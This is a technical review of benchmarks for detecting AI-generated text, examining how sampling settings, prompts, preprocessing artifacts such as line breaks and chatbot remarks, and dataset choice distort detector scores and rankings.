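All three make the text more predictable, and many detectors use predictability to identify machine-written text. Mitchell and colleagues compared plain sampling with top-k (*k* = 40) and top-p (*p* = 0.96) on five open generators. DetectGPT's average AUROC on XSum was 0.97 with plain sampling and 0.98 with either alternative. On WritingPrompts it was 0.97 with plain sampling, 0.97 with top-k and 0.98 with top-p; on the Wikipedia paragraphs, the figures were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. DetectGPT had little room to improve, but the AUROC of a simpler score, the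 average log probability, rose on XSum from 0.83 with plain sampling to 0.87 with top-k and 0.92 with top-p.

Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same generators and datasets and added temperature. The table averages the AUROC over all of them.

| Detector | Plain | Top-k (40) | Top-p (0.96) | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.8683 | 0.8948 | 0.9317 | 0.9780 |
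| DetectGPT | 0.9554 | 0.9584 | 0.9648 | 0.9646 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.9887 | 0.9921 | 0.9982 | 0.9995 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, black-box | 0.9677 | 0.9765 | 0.9925 | 0.9987 |

At a temperature of 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT ranks about one pair in 2,000 wrongly, compared with one in 90 under plain sampling. DetectGPT clearly beats the average log probability under plain sampling but loses to it at 0.8. At 0.6, the average log probability scores 0.997, so a more sophisticated method could score only slightly higher.

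Bao and colleagues generated the ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts at a temperature of 0.8, which they say was meant to make the writing unpredictable and varied. But any temperature below 1 makes a model's output less varied than sampling from its unmodified probabilities would. On ChatGPT's texts, the average log probability scored 0.94 and DetectGPT 0.82, the same reversal as in the open models at this temperature. The temperature is probably not the only cause, since these tests were also black-box, but it is a reason to think ChatGPT would have been harder to detect at a temperature of 1 than the published scores suggest.

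The "plain" results may also slightly overstate how well the detectors work. Mitchell and colleagues describe sampling from the model's raw distribution, but at that time Transformers, the software library that runs the open models, kept only the 50 most likely tokens unless the user turned this limit off. The copied code keeps the limit by default and has a separate option to turn it off. If the 2023 experiments ran the same way, their plain sampling was top-k sampling with *k* = 50.

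In Bao and colleagues' tests, detection by average log probability scored 0.87 with plain sampling, 0.89 with *k* = 40 and 0.92 with *k* = 30. The two steps are about equal, although going from a full vocabulary to 40 tokens ought to make far more difference than going from 40 to 30. The "plain" sampling therefore seems to have been restricted too. If so, truly plain sampling might produce text that is noticeably harder to detect.

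### A different generator

Bao and colleagues' results for GPT-3 and ChatGPT seem to show directly how much detection depends on the model that wrote the text. GPTZero's average AUROC was 0.50 on GPT-3's texts, no better than chance, and 0.93 on ChatGPT's. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's extra training to follow instructions and please human raters pushed it towards high-probability words.

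That explanation is plausible, but the prompts also differed. GPT-3 continued a 30-token opening, while ChatGPT's prompt specified a role, a task and a target length. An instruction to write a short article tends to produce a tidy, self-contained text, while a bare opening can be continued in many ways. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with both kinds of prompt, and both kinds of model with the same prompt.

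The base models are easier to compare because they all continued the same sort of opening. In white-box tests, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.99 on the five main generators and 0.94 on two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In black-box tests, which used the small model GPT-Neo for scoring, the averages were 0.97 and 0.80.

Bao and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo's training data had too little in common with Llama's. It had a lot in common with the data used for most of the original generators. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX trained on the same collection, the Pile, and OPT trained on a larger one that includes it. But Fast-DetectGPT also scored 0.98 on texts from GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, so shared training data is probably only part of the explanation. Llama may write in a way that a much weaker model predicts badly. In either case, the black-box average of 0.97 depends partly on the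 choice of generators.

### Six ways of asking

The trio's prompts vary along with the source and the generator, which makes it hard to say what the wording itself does. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, built a benchmark that varies one thing at a time. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to general questions. Seven open models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, then wrote a counterpart to each text under six different prompts. This produced 504,000 machine texts. The prompts were:

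- Zero-shot: basic information about the text and, usually, its length in characters. For news, the information is a set of highlights from the article, so the model has the main facts.
- Zero-shot with reasoning: the same, plus "Let's think step by step."
- One-shot with reasoning: a human text divided into parts, with a note on what each part does, for the model to follow.
- Style: one human text, with an instruction to imitate its style but ignore its content.
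- Three-shot: three human texts, set out as if the model had written them earlier in the conversation.
- Self-refine: the model writes a draft, lists ways to make it more human-like and revises it. It repeats this up to three times, or until it judges its version to sound more human than the real text.

For every combination of prompt, generating model and source, Xia and colleagues trained two supervised detectors on the resulting texts, one starting from RoBERTa and the other from DeBERTa, both small language models. They then tested each detector on texts from the same generating model and source but produced with the other prompts.

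Changing the prompt between training and testing usually made little difference to detectors' accuracy. But average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors were trained on texts from the three-shot prompt and tested on texts from other prompts, or the reverse. Some detectors trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news, so the kind of text mattered more than the prompt.

The style prompt also contains a human example but had only a small effect, so including human examples may not be enough to make machine text more human. The number of examples may matter, or the fact that they appear as the model's own earlier replies.

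The effect of putting human examples in the prompt also depends on the generator and the type of text. DeBERTa detectors trained and tested on the same prompt were 99.9% accurate on Llama's zero-shot news articles but 79% accurate on its three-shot ones. On news by the smallest Qwen model, they were 100% accurate with either prompt. A news benchmark with one generator could therefore lead researchers to conclude that human examples make detection much harder or that they make no difference, depending on the generator. On abstracts, the three-shot texts were slightly easier to detect than the zero-shot ones for all seven generators.

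Asking for more human-like writing sometimes made the text easier to detect. On Llama's answers to questions, the DeBERTa detector's accuracy was 89% for zero-shot texts and 95% for self-refined ones. The revisions may have added features that were meant to seem human but aren't found in people's writing, and a detector trained on self-refined texts could learn to recognise them. A detector without that training might not show the same gain in accuracy.

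Differences in length may distort these comparisons. The zero-shot prompts state a target length, though models don't always match it, and the three-shot and style prompts state none. In one of the paper's examples, the human text is an 859-character review of a television antenna, while Llama's zero-shot version has about 290 characters and its three-shot version about 1,200. A detector that had learned to associate machine text with short reviews would do badly on longer ones, even if the writing were otherwise the same. This could explain some of the drop for three-shot prompts.

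To look for an explanation, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of the language, such as the share of passive verbs and the frequency of "we", and checked whether a detector's accuracy changed along with them. Across all models and sources, no feature had a correlation with accuracy above 0.12 when the prompt changed. The correlations were much stronger for particular combinations of model and source. For Llama's reviews, the correlation between accuracy and the number of short sentences was above 0.7. The human review of the antenna has five sentences of ten words or fewer, while Llama's six versions have none, one or two.

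These stronger figures need some caution, because each is the highest of 80 and a few would look high by chance. After a strict correction for this, only two or three features were still significantly linked to accuracy when the prompt changed. Even so, the weak overall correlations suggest that prompts do not simply strengthen or weaken a single trait of machine writing.

The study is a limited guide to the trio because it includes no fiction and tested only supervised detectors, which don't rely on token probabilities. Zero-shot detectors might well react more strongly to the prompts, because they don't see the context that the highlights and example texts provide.

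### Human examples and further training

Thorat and Caines built their benchmark, DACTYL, around prompts that contain human-written examples. It covers tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and creative writing. Its human stories come from the same Reddit forum as those in WritingPrompts. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, generated the main machine texts. The prompt includes one human text for most domains and five for tweets. To get an abstract, for instance, the prompt gives the title of a real paper and an abstract from another paper in the same subject.

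RAID, a much larger benchmark, leaves human-written examples out of its prompts on the grounds that people don't usually provide them. MAGE, another large benchmark, has models continue an opening or write on a topic, with or without extra context. Thorat and Caines argue, however, that someone who wants to avoid detection might reasonably try pasting in a human text. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different users. A student in a hurry probably types only the essay question, while someone who produces fake reviews for a living has good reason to experiment.

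Examples in a prompt can influence the subject of the generated text as well as its style. The human tweets come from accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. One prompt contains five tweets meant to spread fear, two of which mention a company called Koch Farms. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded with a complaint about a Koch Farms turkey and a warning not to buy it. The output takes its subject and hashtags from human writing, even though the prompt does not fix the topic as an opening or a title would. To keep such borrowings from linking the training and test data, Thorat and Caines took the examples for each part of the dataset only from human tweets in that part.

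The generators also affected which human tweets the benchmark includes. Many models refused to write tweets in the style of toxic examples, so Thorat and Caines ran a toxicity classifier on the human tweets and removed those that scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made generation possible, but it left only propaganda tweets with low toxicity scores in the human half. A detector's false positive rate on these tweets may not apply to the more toxic ones that were removed.

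DACTYL's review prompts were designed with more care. They specify a star rating, and the machine reviews are spread evenly over the five ratings. MAGE had reported that about 40% of its machine-written Yelp reviews were positive, compared with 30% of the human ones, so a detector could have gained an advantage just by recognising praise. The trio's role prompts have no similar control, so ChatGPT could give its stories happier endings than Reddit's writers do.

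For DACTYL, Thorat and Caines also drew the temperature and top-p at random instead of using one setting for all texts. Temperature lies between 0 and 1 for most models and between 0 and 2 for those from OpenAI and Google, while top-p lies between 0 and 1 for all of them. This avoids tying the results to a single setting, but it doesn't match ordinary use. Half of the top-p values should fall below 0.5, and at those values the generator always picks a token whose probability is above 0.5. Much of the text is therefore likely to be more predictable than normal chatbot output, which should help detectors that rely on probability.

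Thorat and Caines report that many existing detectors nevertheless struggled on DACTYL, though Pangram did much better than the others. The human examples in the prompts may be the reason, but comparing DACTYL with an older benchmark can't establish that, because the generators, domains and sampling settings also differ. A fair test would compare DACTYL's texts with ones the same models wrote without examples.

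The design does include such a control for a second kind of machine text. Thorat and Caines took 18 small language models and trained them further on human writing from particular domains, teaching them only to predict the next word of, say, a review. Comparing each model's output before and after this training isolates its effect. Detectors, including those Thorat and Caines had trained on DACTYL itself, did worse on the texts produced after the training.

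This makes sense given how detectors work. A prompt can instruct a model to sound like a person, but further training moves the probabilities from which it draws every word closer to those of human writers in that domain. Such training has also become affordable. According to the paper, the usual method needs 58 GB of graphics memory for a model with seven billion parameters, while the newer APOLLO-Mini needs less than 20 GB, which fits on a single high-end consumer card.

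But further training doesn't make text undetectable. Thorat and Caines describe an earlier study in which researchers trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then built a classifier to recognise its output. The classifier was 96% accurate, while human judges were 55% accurate. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on such reviews, and a detector without access to a particular modified model faces a harder task. The benchmark can't show how well such a detector would do, because none of its generators were trained further on news, abstracts or stories for the benchmark.

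A more demanding set of machine texts does not guarantee a detector that works elsewhere either. Thorat and Caines trained classifiers on DACTYL in two ways and tested them on student essays from other datasets. With the standard method, which penalises each wrong label, the lowest false positive rate (the share of human essays flagged as machine-written) was 91%. With a method that rewards ranking machine texts above human ones, the lowest rate was 0.66%, and the classifier still detected 84% of the machine essays. The standard method was marginally better on DACTYL's own essays.

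## Trimming and cleaning the pairs, and the clues that remain

The code that Mitchell and colleagues released for DetectGPT edits each pair of texts before any detector scores it, mainly to make the two texts match in length and formatting. Some edits change only one text, which can create a new difference unrelated to authorship.

### Line breaks and punctuation

The code replaces every line break in the human texts with a space but keeps any line breaks in the machine texts. The modified copy of Bao's *data_builder.py* also keeps them in replies from chat models. If ChatGPT divides its 150-word article into three paragraphs, a detector receives it that way, while the BBC article arrives as a single block. A program that labelled a text "machine" whenever it contained a line break would never flag a human text, and it might catch many of ChatGPT's.

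Many scoring models used in zero-shot detection treat a line break as a token with its own probability, so line breaks can affect a score even though the detectors don't test for them specifically. BBC articles usually start a new paragraph every sentence or two. Without these breaks, the human text may be slightly harder to predict and so score as slightly more human. The effect is probably small, and removing the line breaks from both texts and rescoring them would measure it.

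WritingPrompts needs more repair because the dataset puts spaces between words and punctuation, as in "do n't". Those spaces would identify nearly every human story, so the code applies twenty replacement rules to close them up. The rules are crude. One replaces two dots and a space with three dots and a space, which turns an ordinary three-dot ellipsis into four dots. Another removes the space before an apostrophe, which attaches an opening single quotation mark to the previous word. Both add oddities that weren't in the original stories. A third rule capitalises a lower-case "i" that stands alone, which removes a habit that might have helped to identify the writer as human.

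Formatting alone can be enough to tell human and machine text apart. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts from six published resources. Two of the sets, one from the benchmark M4 and one from a 2024 competition that reused its data, contain arXiv abstracts. The human abstracts kept their original line wrapping, at about 76 characters, while most of the machine text had much longer lines. Every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. Checking only for a double space was 99% accurate in classifying the competition's abstracts. COLING, a 2025 successor, no longer had the double-space difference, but 91% of its human arXiv abstracts still contained a line break, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

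Some detectors cannot use such a clue. DeBERTa discards extra spaces and line breaks when it splits a text into tokens. Detectors built on it reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight) of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three arXiv sets, while a simple classifier that used 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, reached 0.95 or more. Differences between detectors' scores on these sets therefore partly reflect how the detectors split text into tokens.

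Line breaks also misled a classifier trained on the full COLING data, which covers many kinds of text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and analysed them with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from each feature. The most influential feature on COLING was the number of paragraphs. Human texts that the classifier labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged as machine-written had a median of one, as did the machine texts it caught. It wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts in the test (2,753 of 3,720), despite an F1 score of about 0.80.

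The same classifier would probably do badly on the human texts in the three datasets, because DetectGPT's code turns each text into a single paragraph. Its errors there would be weak evidence of how well it recognises BBC journalism.

Pudasaini and colleagues also trained classifiers on PAN CLEF, a collection of essays, news and fiction. The diversity of parts of speech was the most influential feature there. One classifier scored an F1 of 0.97 on PAN CLEF but 0.67 on COLING, and the researchers conclude that such classifiers learn the quirks of a dataset instead of signs of machine authorship.

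That is plausible, but the features may also explain part of the drop. The paper defines diversity as the Shannon entropy of the parts of speech, and reports averages of about 2.3 for PAN CLEF's human texts and 12.0 for COLING's. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 equally common parts of speech, so the team probably calculated this feature differently for the two datasets. If so, a classifier that relied on it would fail on the second dataset even if the writing were identical.

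### Cutting both texts to the same length

After generation, the code counts the words in both texts and cuts the longer one to the length of the shorter, so a detector cannot tell them apart by length. In XSum and WritingPrompts, it always cuts the human text, which is much longer.

The lengths don't quite match, because the code counts two words separated only by a line break as one. A ChatGPT article in four paragraphs is therefore three words longer than its human partner.

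Cutting could also introduce a new difference. The human text is now the opening of a longer story or report, and it usually stops mid-sentence. ChatGPT was asked for about 150 words, so its text may well be complete. A detector could separate the two by looking for an ending, or just for a final full stop. If sentences average 15 to 20 words, a cut at an arbitrary word falls at the end of a sentence in only one of every 15 to 20 texts. This is an inference from how the code builds the pairs, not a measured effect. It applies less to base models, which usually reach the 200-token limit and also stop mid-sentence.

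In PubMedQA, the code usually cuts the machine text instead and leaves the human one whole, because the human texts are short and a base model can continue to 200 tokens. Before that, the code cuts the machine text at a second "Question:" if one appears, since a base model may answer one question and then invent another. ChatGPT's answers have a target of 50 words, so either text may be longer.

Builders can also match lengths without cutting any text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) pairs each human answer with a machine answer whose word count is within 20% of its own, but this method can distort the sample. One of the paper's two sources is HC3, a set of questions answered by people and by ChatGPT. The median machine answer in HC3 has about 1,000 characters and the median human answer about 400, according to *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024). Matching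 is therefore likely to favour unusually long human answers and unusually short machine ones.

Length matters in training as well as in testing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found that a supervised detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts at its default threshold. Training with matched lengths cut this to 13.2%. The detector had apparently learned to treat brevity as a sign of machine writing, so anyone using it to check a short message would have risked the same error.

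### The opening that both texts share

The opening that the generator continues, 15% to 20% of a base model's text in XSum and WritingPrompts, stays in both texts. Keeping it ensures that both texts start on the same subject and in the same words, but it also dilutes the score. Suppose a detector averages the log probability per token, and a fraction *f* of the text is shared opening. The score is then

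$$S = f\,a + (1-f)\,b$$

where *a* is the average over the opening and *b* the average over the rest. Since *a* is the same for both members of a pair, the average gap between machine and human scores is

$$\bar{S}_M - \bar{S}_H = (1-f)\,(\bar{b}_M - \bar{b}_H)$$

With *f* = 0.2, a gap of 0.5 in the generated part shrinks to 0.4 in the whole text. The openings also add noise, because AUROC mostly compares machine texts with human texts on other subjects, whose openings may be easier or harder to predict. Both effects make detection look somewhat harder than it would be if the generator had written the whole text. They are probably strongest in PubMedQA, where the shared question makes up more of the text.

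One remedy is to remove the opening from both texts before scoring. The modified copy of Bao's script has an option for this, but it doesn't work because the function stores the trimmed text under a new name and then returns the original. Anyone who switched it on would wrongly believe they had tested texts without shared openings. A better remedy for zero-shot detectors would be to keep the opening in the scoring model's input but leave its tokens out of the average, so that the later probabilities are still calculated with the context they need.

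Chat models cause a further problem, because the script adds the human opening to any ChatGPT reply that doesn't start with it. If a reply began with "Sure! Here is your article:" and then gave the article, the finished text would contain the opening, the remark, and the opening again. For Claude, the script deletes only the exact remark "Here's the article:" and leaves every other version in place.

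### Chatbot remarks in DetectRL

Remarks like these also turned up in large numbers in *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark meant to test detectors under more realistic conditions. It uses 2,800 human texts from each of XSum, WritingPrompts, arXiv abstracts and Yelp reviews. Four chat models wrote counterparts from a news summary, a story premise, a paper's title or a review's first sentence. The prompt also asked for the same number of sentences as the human text. Other versions of the machine texts used different prompts, paraphrasing, deliberate spelling errors or a mixture of sources.

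A RoBERTa classifier trained on DetectRL averaged an AUROC of 0.9998 over the four kinds of text. The best zero-shot method, Binoculars, averaged 0.84.

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, searched 56,000 of DetectRL's machine-generated texts for signs that a chatbot was talking to its user. They found possible signs in 20,325 (36%). The table counts each text once, under the first pattern it matched.

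| Pattern | ChatGPT | Claude Instant | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, such as "Sure! Here is..." | 8 | 13,261 | 1,585 | 1,352 |
| Refusal to do the task | 6 | 448 | 1,703 | 27 |
| Words from the prompt, or a summary of the edits | 9 | 79 | 38 | 520 |
| Task words, such as "academic article" | 264 | 8 | 457 | 91 |
| Chat labels or system messages | 0 | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| Share of the model's texts | 2% | 98.5% | 30% | 14% |

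These counts include some false alarms, mostly among the task words, since a real news report can contain the word "article". But the Claude figure is hard to dispute, because 94.7% of Claude's texts match the introduction pattern. Refusals are a different flaw. PaLM 2 refused 396 of 700 requests for stories when the prompt included human examples, and a detector can recognise "I'm not able to help with that" without being able to recognise a machine-written story.

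Dingfelder and Riess deleted the refusals from the data. For the other patterns, they removed the text from the start of the remark to the next colon or end of a sentence. To find remarks that this had missed, they trained a detector on the uncleaned data and picked out the cleaned texts that it still rated as very likely machine-written. To find texts that had lost too much, they looked for very short ones and for large differences in length from the human counterpart. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to clean both groups again, with instructions to remove only the remarks.

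The search for surviving remarks selects the most recognisable machine texts for extra editing. If GPT-4.1 mini changed more than it was asked to, those additional changes, and not just the removal of the remarks, could have made the cleaned benchmark harder.

A RoBERTa detector trained on the original Claude texts was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test data. In the example that Dingfelder and Riess analysed with SHAP, words from the introduction were among the ten most influential. When a typical chatbot introduction was added to 560 human texts, the detector labelled 492 of them machine-written, while a detector trained on the cleaned data labelled only 16 that way.

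Cleaning made much less difference to how well detectors worked on unfamiliar texts. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other kinds of text and other generators. The first scored an AUROC of 0.878 whether or not the test texts had been cleaned. The second scored 0.854 on cleaned texts and 0.846 on uncleaned ones. The first detector must have learned more than chatbot introductions, because otherwise its score would have fallen sharply on the cleaned texts. But this was a fairly weak test, because the other generators produced far fewer such remarks than Claude did.

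It is still unclear how much the remarks inflated the scores on DetectRL's original leaderboard. The supervised detectors could learn the remarks in training and the zero-shot methods couldn't, so the remarks may explain part of the gap between RoBERTa and Binoculars. Dingfelder and Riess leave the full rerun to future work. A smaller test would be to train and test RoBERTa on ChatGPT's texts alone, since only 2% of these matched any pattern.

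### A clue created by cleaning

Careful cleaning can also add a shortcut. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) collected 3,000 social media posts that people wrote about disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. They reduced each post to a list of facts, such as the place and the number of deaths, and had a Qwen model write a new post from the list. The benchmark also contains a proofread version of each human post and a more emotional version of each machine post.

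OSM-Det, a detector designed for social media, scored an AUROC of 0.521 on these texts. When Zhou and Zhan retrained its final layer on posts about other disasters, the score rose to 0.817. To check what the retrained detector might be using, they gave a simple classifier seven features: word count, character count, and whether the post contained a hashtag, a link, a user mention, an em dash or a retweet marker ("RT") with no user name after it. On the original human posts and the plain machine posts, this classifier scored 0.784 and the retrained detector scored 0.733.

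The classifier gave the most weight to the retweet marker "RT", which stood alone in 10.8% of the machine posts and in none of the human ones. The team caused this when it removed user names the generator had invented but left the "RT" behind. The posts also differed in user mentions, which appeared in 43% of the original human posts and 6% of the machine posts.

Zhou and Zhan then removed hashtags, links, mentions, retweet markers and long dashes from all the texts and retrained the detector. On the original human posts and plain machine posts, its AUROC fell from 0.733 to 0.594, losing about 60% of its advantage over chance. On the full benchmark, it fell from 0.817 to 0.735.

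These lower scores could be too low or too high. If people really do use more hashtags than Qwen, removing hashtags removed legitimate evidence. The procedure also did not equalise length. The original human posts averaged 15 words and the plain machine posts 13, so part of the remaining 0.594 could still come from a length shortcut.

### How to check a benchmark

Gritsai and colleagues proposed several general measures of dataset quality and applied them to 18 datasets. In one test, they replaced many of the words in each text with synonyms and measured how much its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, changed. If the embeddings of human texts changed much more than those of machine texts, or the reverse, they took this as a sign of poor data. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their tests.

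This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The paper sets no pass marks, and its measures count any difference between human and machine text as a flaw, including the real differences that a detector needs. One measure also has a mathematical problem. It compares the distribution *h* of a property in human texts with its distribution *m* in machine texts:

$$\left|D_{KL}(h\,\|\,m) - D_{KL}(m\,\|\,h)\right|$$

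Each term measures how poorly one distribution approximates the other. If the two are bell curves of equal width, the terms are equal and the result is zero, however far apart the curves are. A low value therefore can't show that the two kinds of text are alike.

Simple classifiers are easier to interpret. A length-only classifier uses only the length of each text, and a punctuation-only classifier uses only punctuation and spacing. If either one scores well above chance, a detector could too, without learning anything about writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran such checks on their ten sets, six of which appear below. Their formatting check used line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes. Normalising means giving both halves the same spacing, quotation marks and dashes.

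| Texts | Length only (AUROC) | Formatting only (AUROC) | 27 surface features (macro-F1) | The same 27 after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts, 2024 competition | 0.503 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| arXiv abstracts, M4 | 0.635 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| Peer reviews, M4 | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| Introductions to papers, IDMGSP | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Computer science abstracts, GPABench2 | 0.596 | 0.547 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
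| Computer science abstracts, CHEAT | 0.669 | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.831 |

The competition's abstracts pass the length check perfectly and fail the formatting check almost completely, so one check isn't enough. The GPABench2 abstracts do fairly well on both, but the 27 features still separate the human and AI versions after normalising. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this mainly to average word length, which they regard as a real difference in style. A high score on a surface check is therefore a reason to look for the source of the difference, because only some differences come from how the builders handled the files.

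On XSum and WritingPrompts, a length-only classifier should score about 0.5 because of the trimming. Running it on character counts as well as word counts would be worthwhile, since trimming equalises only the number of words. A punctuation-only classifier should include line breaks, four-dot ellipses and whether the text ends with a complete sentence. *SV-Detect* (2026) uses a longer list for a similar check, with Markdown formatting, leftover chat labels, refusals and connectives such as "Moreover". Connectives are better tested separately, because frequent use of "Moreover" may be a real feature of the generator's writing.

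The remaining check is to normalise both halves and run the detector again. For these three benchmarks, this would mean removing line breaks from the machine texts too, and ending every text at its last complete sentence. A large drop in the score would suggest that the detector had been relying on formatting or endings.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also ran the test in the other direction, giving machine-written texts the line wrapping and punctuation style of the human ones without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same texts in the machine style. On the three arXiv sets, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions of a public detector trained on HC3, beyond the control's effect. The average score of RADAR, another detector tested on the same flawed data, hardly changed, so only the first detector depended on the formatting differences.

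Normalising the training data helped as well. Detectors trained on the flawed sets had a macro-F1 of 0.33 on benchmarks with clean formatting, which is what a detector gets on balanced data by giving every text the same label. Detectors trained on the normalised sets reached 0.65. That is still poor, so formatting can't have been the only reason they did badly on new data.

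## How detector scores differ across news, biomedical answers and stories

Papers that test on XSum, WritingPrompts and PubMedQA often summarize each detector by its average score across the three, which can hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the AUROCs that Bao and colleagues published in 2023 for text by ChatGPT and GPT-4. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and the average log probability all used GPT-Neo as the scoring model.

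| Detector | ChatGPT: news | ChatGPT: stories | ChatGPT: biomedical | GPT-4: news | GPT-4: stories | GPT-4: biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.961 | 0.850 |
| DetectGPT | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.744 | 0.566 | 0.622 | 0.681 |
| Average log probability | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.878 | 0.798 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| GPTZero | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.982 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
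| RoBERTa-base | 0.915 | 0.708 | 0.619 | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.531 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.382 | 0.607 |

On ChatGPT's text, PubMedQA was the hardest set for every detector except RoBERTa-large, which did worst on stories.

On text generated by GPT-3, all six detectors did worst on PubMedQA, the set of biomedical answers. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, scored 0.94 on news, 0.95 on stories and 0.72 on PubMedQA. On text from the newer GPT-4, only Fast-DetectGPT did worst on PubMedQA, and DetectGPT did best on it. PubMedQA is usually the hardest of the three, but how much harder depends on the generator and the detector.

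### When the choice of datasets decides the winner

Mitchell and colleagues compared their method, DetectGPT, with OpenAI's two supervised RoBERTa detectors on text by GPT-3 and Jurassic-2. They said it performed on a par with the supervised detectors on average. The table gives the mean score over the two generators.

| | DetectGPT | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| Stories | 0.855 | 0.895 |
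| Biomedical answers | 0.805 | 0.675 |
| Average of all three | 0.833 | 0.823 |
| Average of news and stories | 0.848 | 0.898 |

RoBERTa-large scores 0.06 higher than DetectGPT on news and 0.04 higher on stories, but 0.13 lower on biomedical answers (PubMedQA). DetectGPT's average across all three is therefore 0.01 higher. Without PubMedQA, RoBERTa-large's average is 0.05 higher.

If PubMedQA has a weight of *w* in the average and the other two sets share the rest equally, DetectGPT's lead is

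$$0.13\,w - 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.18\,w - 0.05$$

The two detectors tie when *w*, the weight on PubMedQA, is about 0.28. An ordinary average of three sets gives PubMedQA a weight of 0.33, just enough for DetectGPT to come first. With a second set of news or stories with similar scores, the weight would have been 0.25 and RoBERTa-large would have come first.

In Bao and colleagues' results, the ranking of detectors also depends on which sets are included. With GPT-3, DetectGPT beats the average log probability by 0.78 to 0.75 over all three sets, but loses by 0.81 to 0.84 on news and stories alone. With GPT-4, GPTZero scores well above Fast-DetectGPT on news (0.98 against 0.91) and well below it on stories (0.83 against 0.96), and the two tie on biomedical answers.

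An equal average of the scores treats news, fiction and biomedical writing as equally important, but few users have equal amounts of each to check. An editor screening news submissions would do better to look at the news scores.

### The generator can change the ranking too

In Bao and colleagues' tests, average log probability scored lower than DetectGPT on text from open base models but higher on text from ChatGPT. The two sets of tests also differed in sampling temperature and in the detectors' access to the generator, and the base-model tests used Wikipedia paragraphs instead of PubMedQA.

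The GPT-3 results allow a closer comparison with the ChatGPT results because both use the same three sources and scoring model, although the prompts differed. DetectGPT was slightly ahead on GPT-3's text but well behind on ChatGPT's.

Chen and Khisti (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. They prompted every generator with the first 30 tokens of texts from XSum, WritingPrompts and the Wikipedia set SQuAD, and scored all the output with GPT-2 Large. DetectGPT scored higher than the average log probability on text by GPT-2 XL (0.94 against 0.85) and GPT-J (0.80 against 0.75), but lower on text by Llama 2 (0.87 against 0.94) and Llama 3 (0.86 against 0.94). The datasets, prompt format and scoring model were the same for every generator, so the generator seems to have caused this reversal.

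It is less clear what about the Llama models caused this. Bao and colleagues had also tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the average log probability scored only 0.68 on its text, even when Llama 2 itself computed the probabilities. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. If Chen and Khisti used one trained for chat, their result would support Bao and colleagues' suggestion that such training makes a model choose high-probability words more often.

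### Possible reasons for the differences

Bao and colleagues guessed that GPTZero did best on news because its developers had trained it mainly on news. This fits its results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 but not those for GPT-3, where it scored 0.49 on news and 0.60 on stories. If GPTZero had simply learned what news looks like, it should have kept some advantage on GPT-3's news. It may have learned from news written by ChatGPT or similar models, but only its developers could confirm that. Training a detector on news can't explain the results of zero-shot detectors, which also did worse on PubMedQA.

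Medical vocabulary may also make detection harder. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for running 61 detectors of AI-generated text, images and audio, attributes the low scores it reports on PubMedQA to this vocabulary but doesn't test the explanation. It is plausible, because the name of a rare drug is hard to predict whether a person or a model writes it, and such words add noise to any score based on probability.

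The average log probability scored 0.57 on GPT-3's biomedical answers and 0.88 on ChatGPT's. Both models answered questions from the same source, so medical vocabulary alone can't make the task hard.

The results from different scoring models also count against this explanation. If unfamiliar words were the problem, a scoring model trained on more medical text should do better. But on GPT-3's biomedical answers, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.76 with GPT-2, 0.72 with GPT-Neo and 0.67 with GPT-J, and GPT-2 is the only one of the three not trained on the Pile's PubMed abstracts. On news, GPT-2 gave the lowest score of the three.

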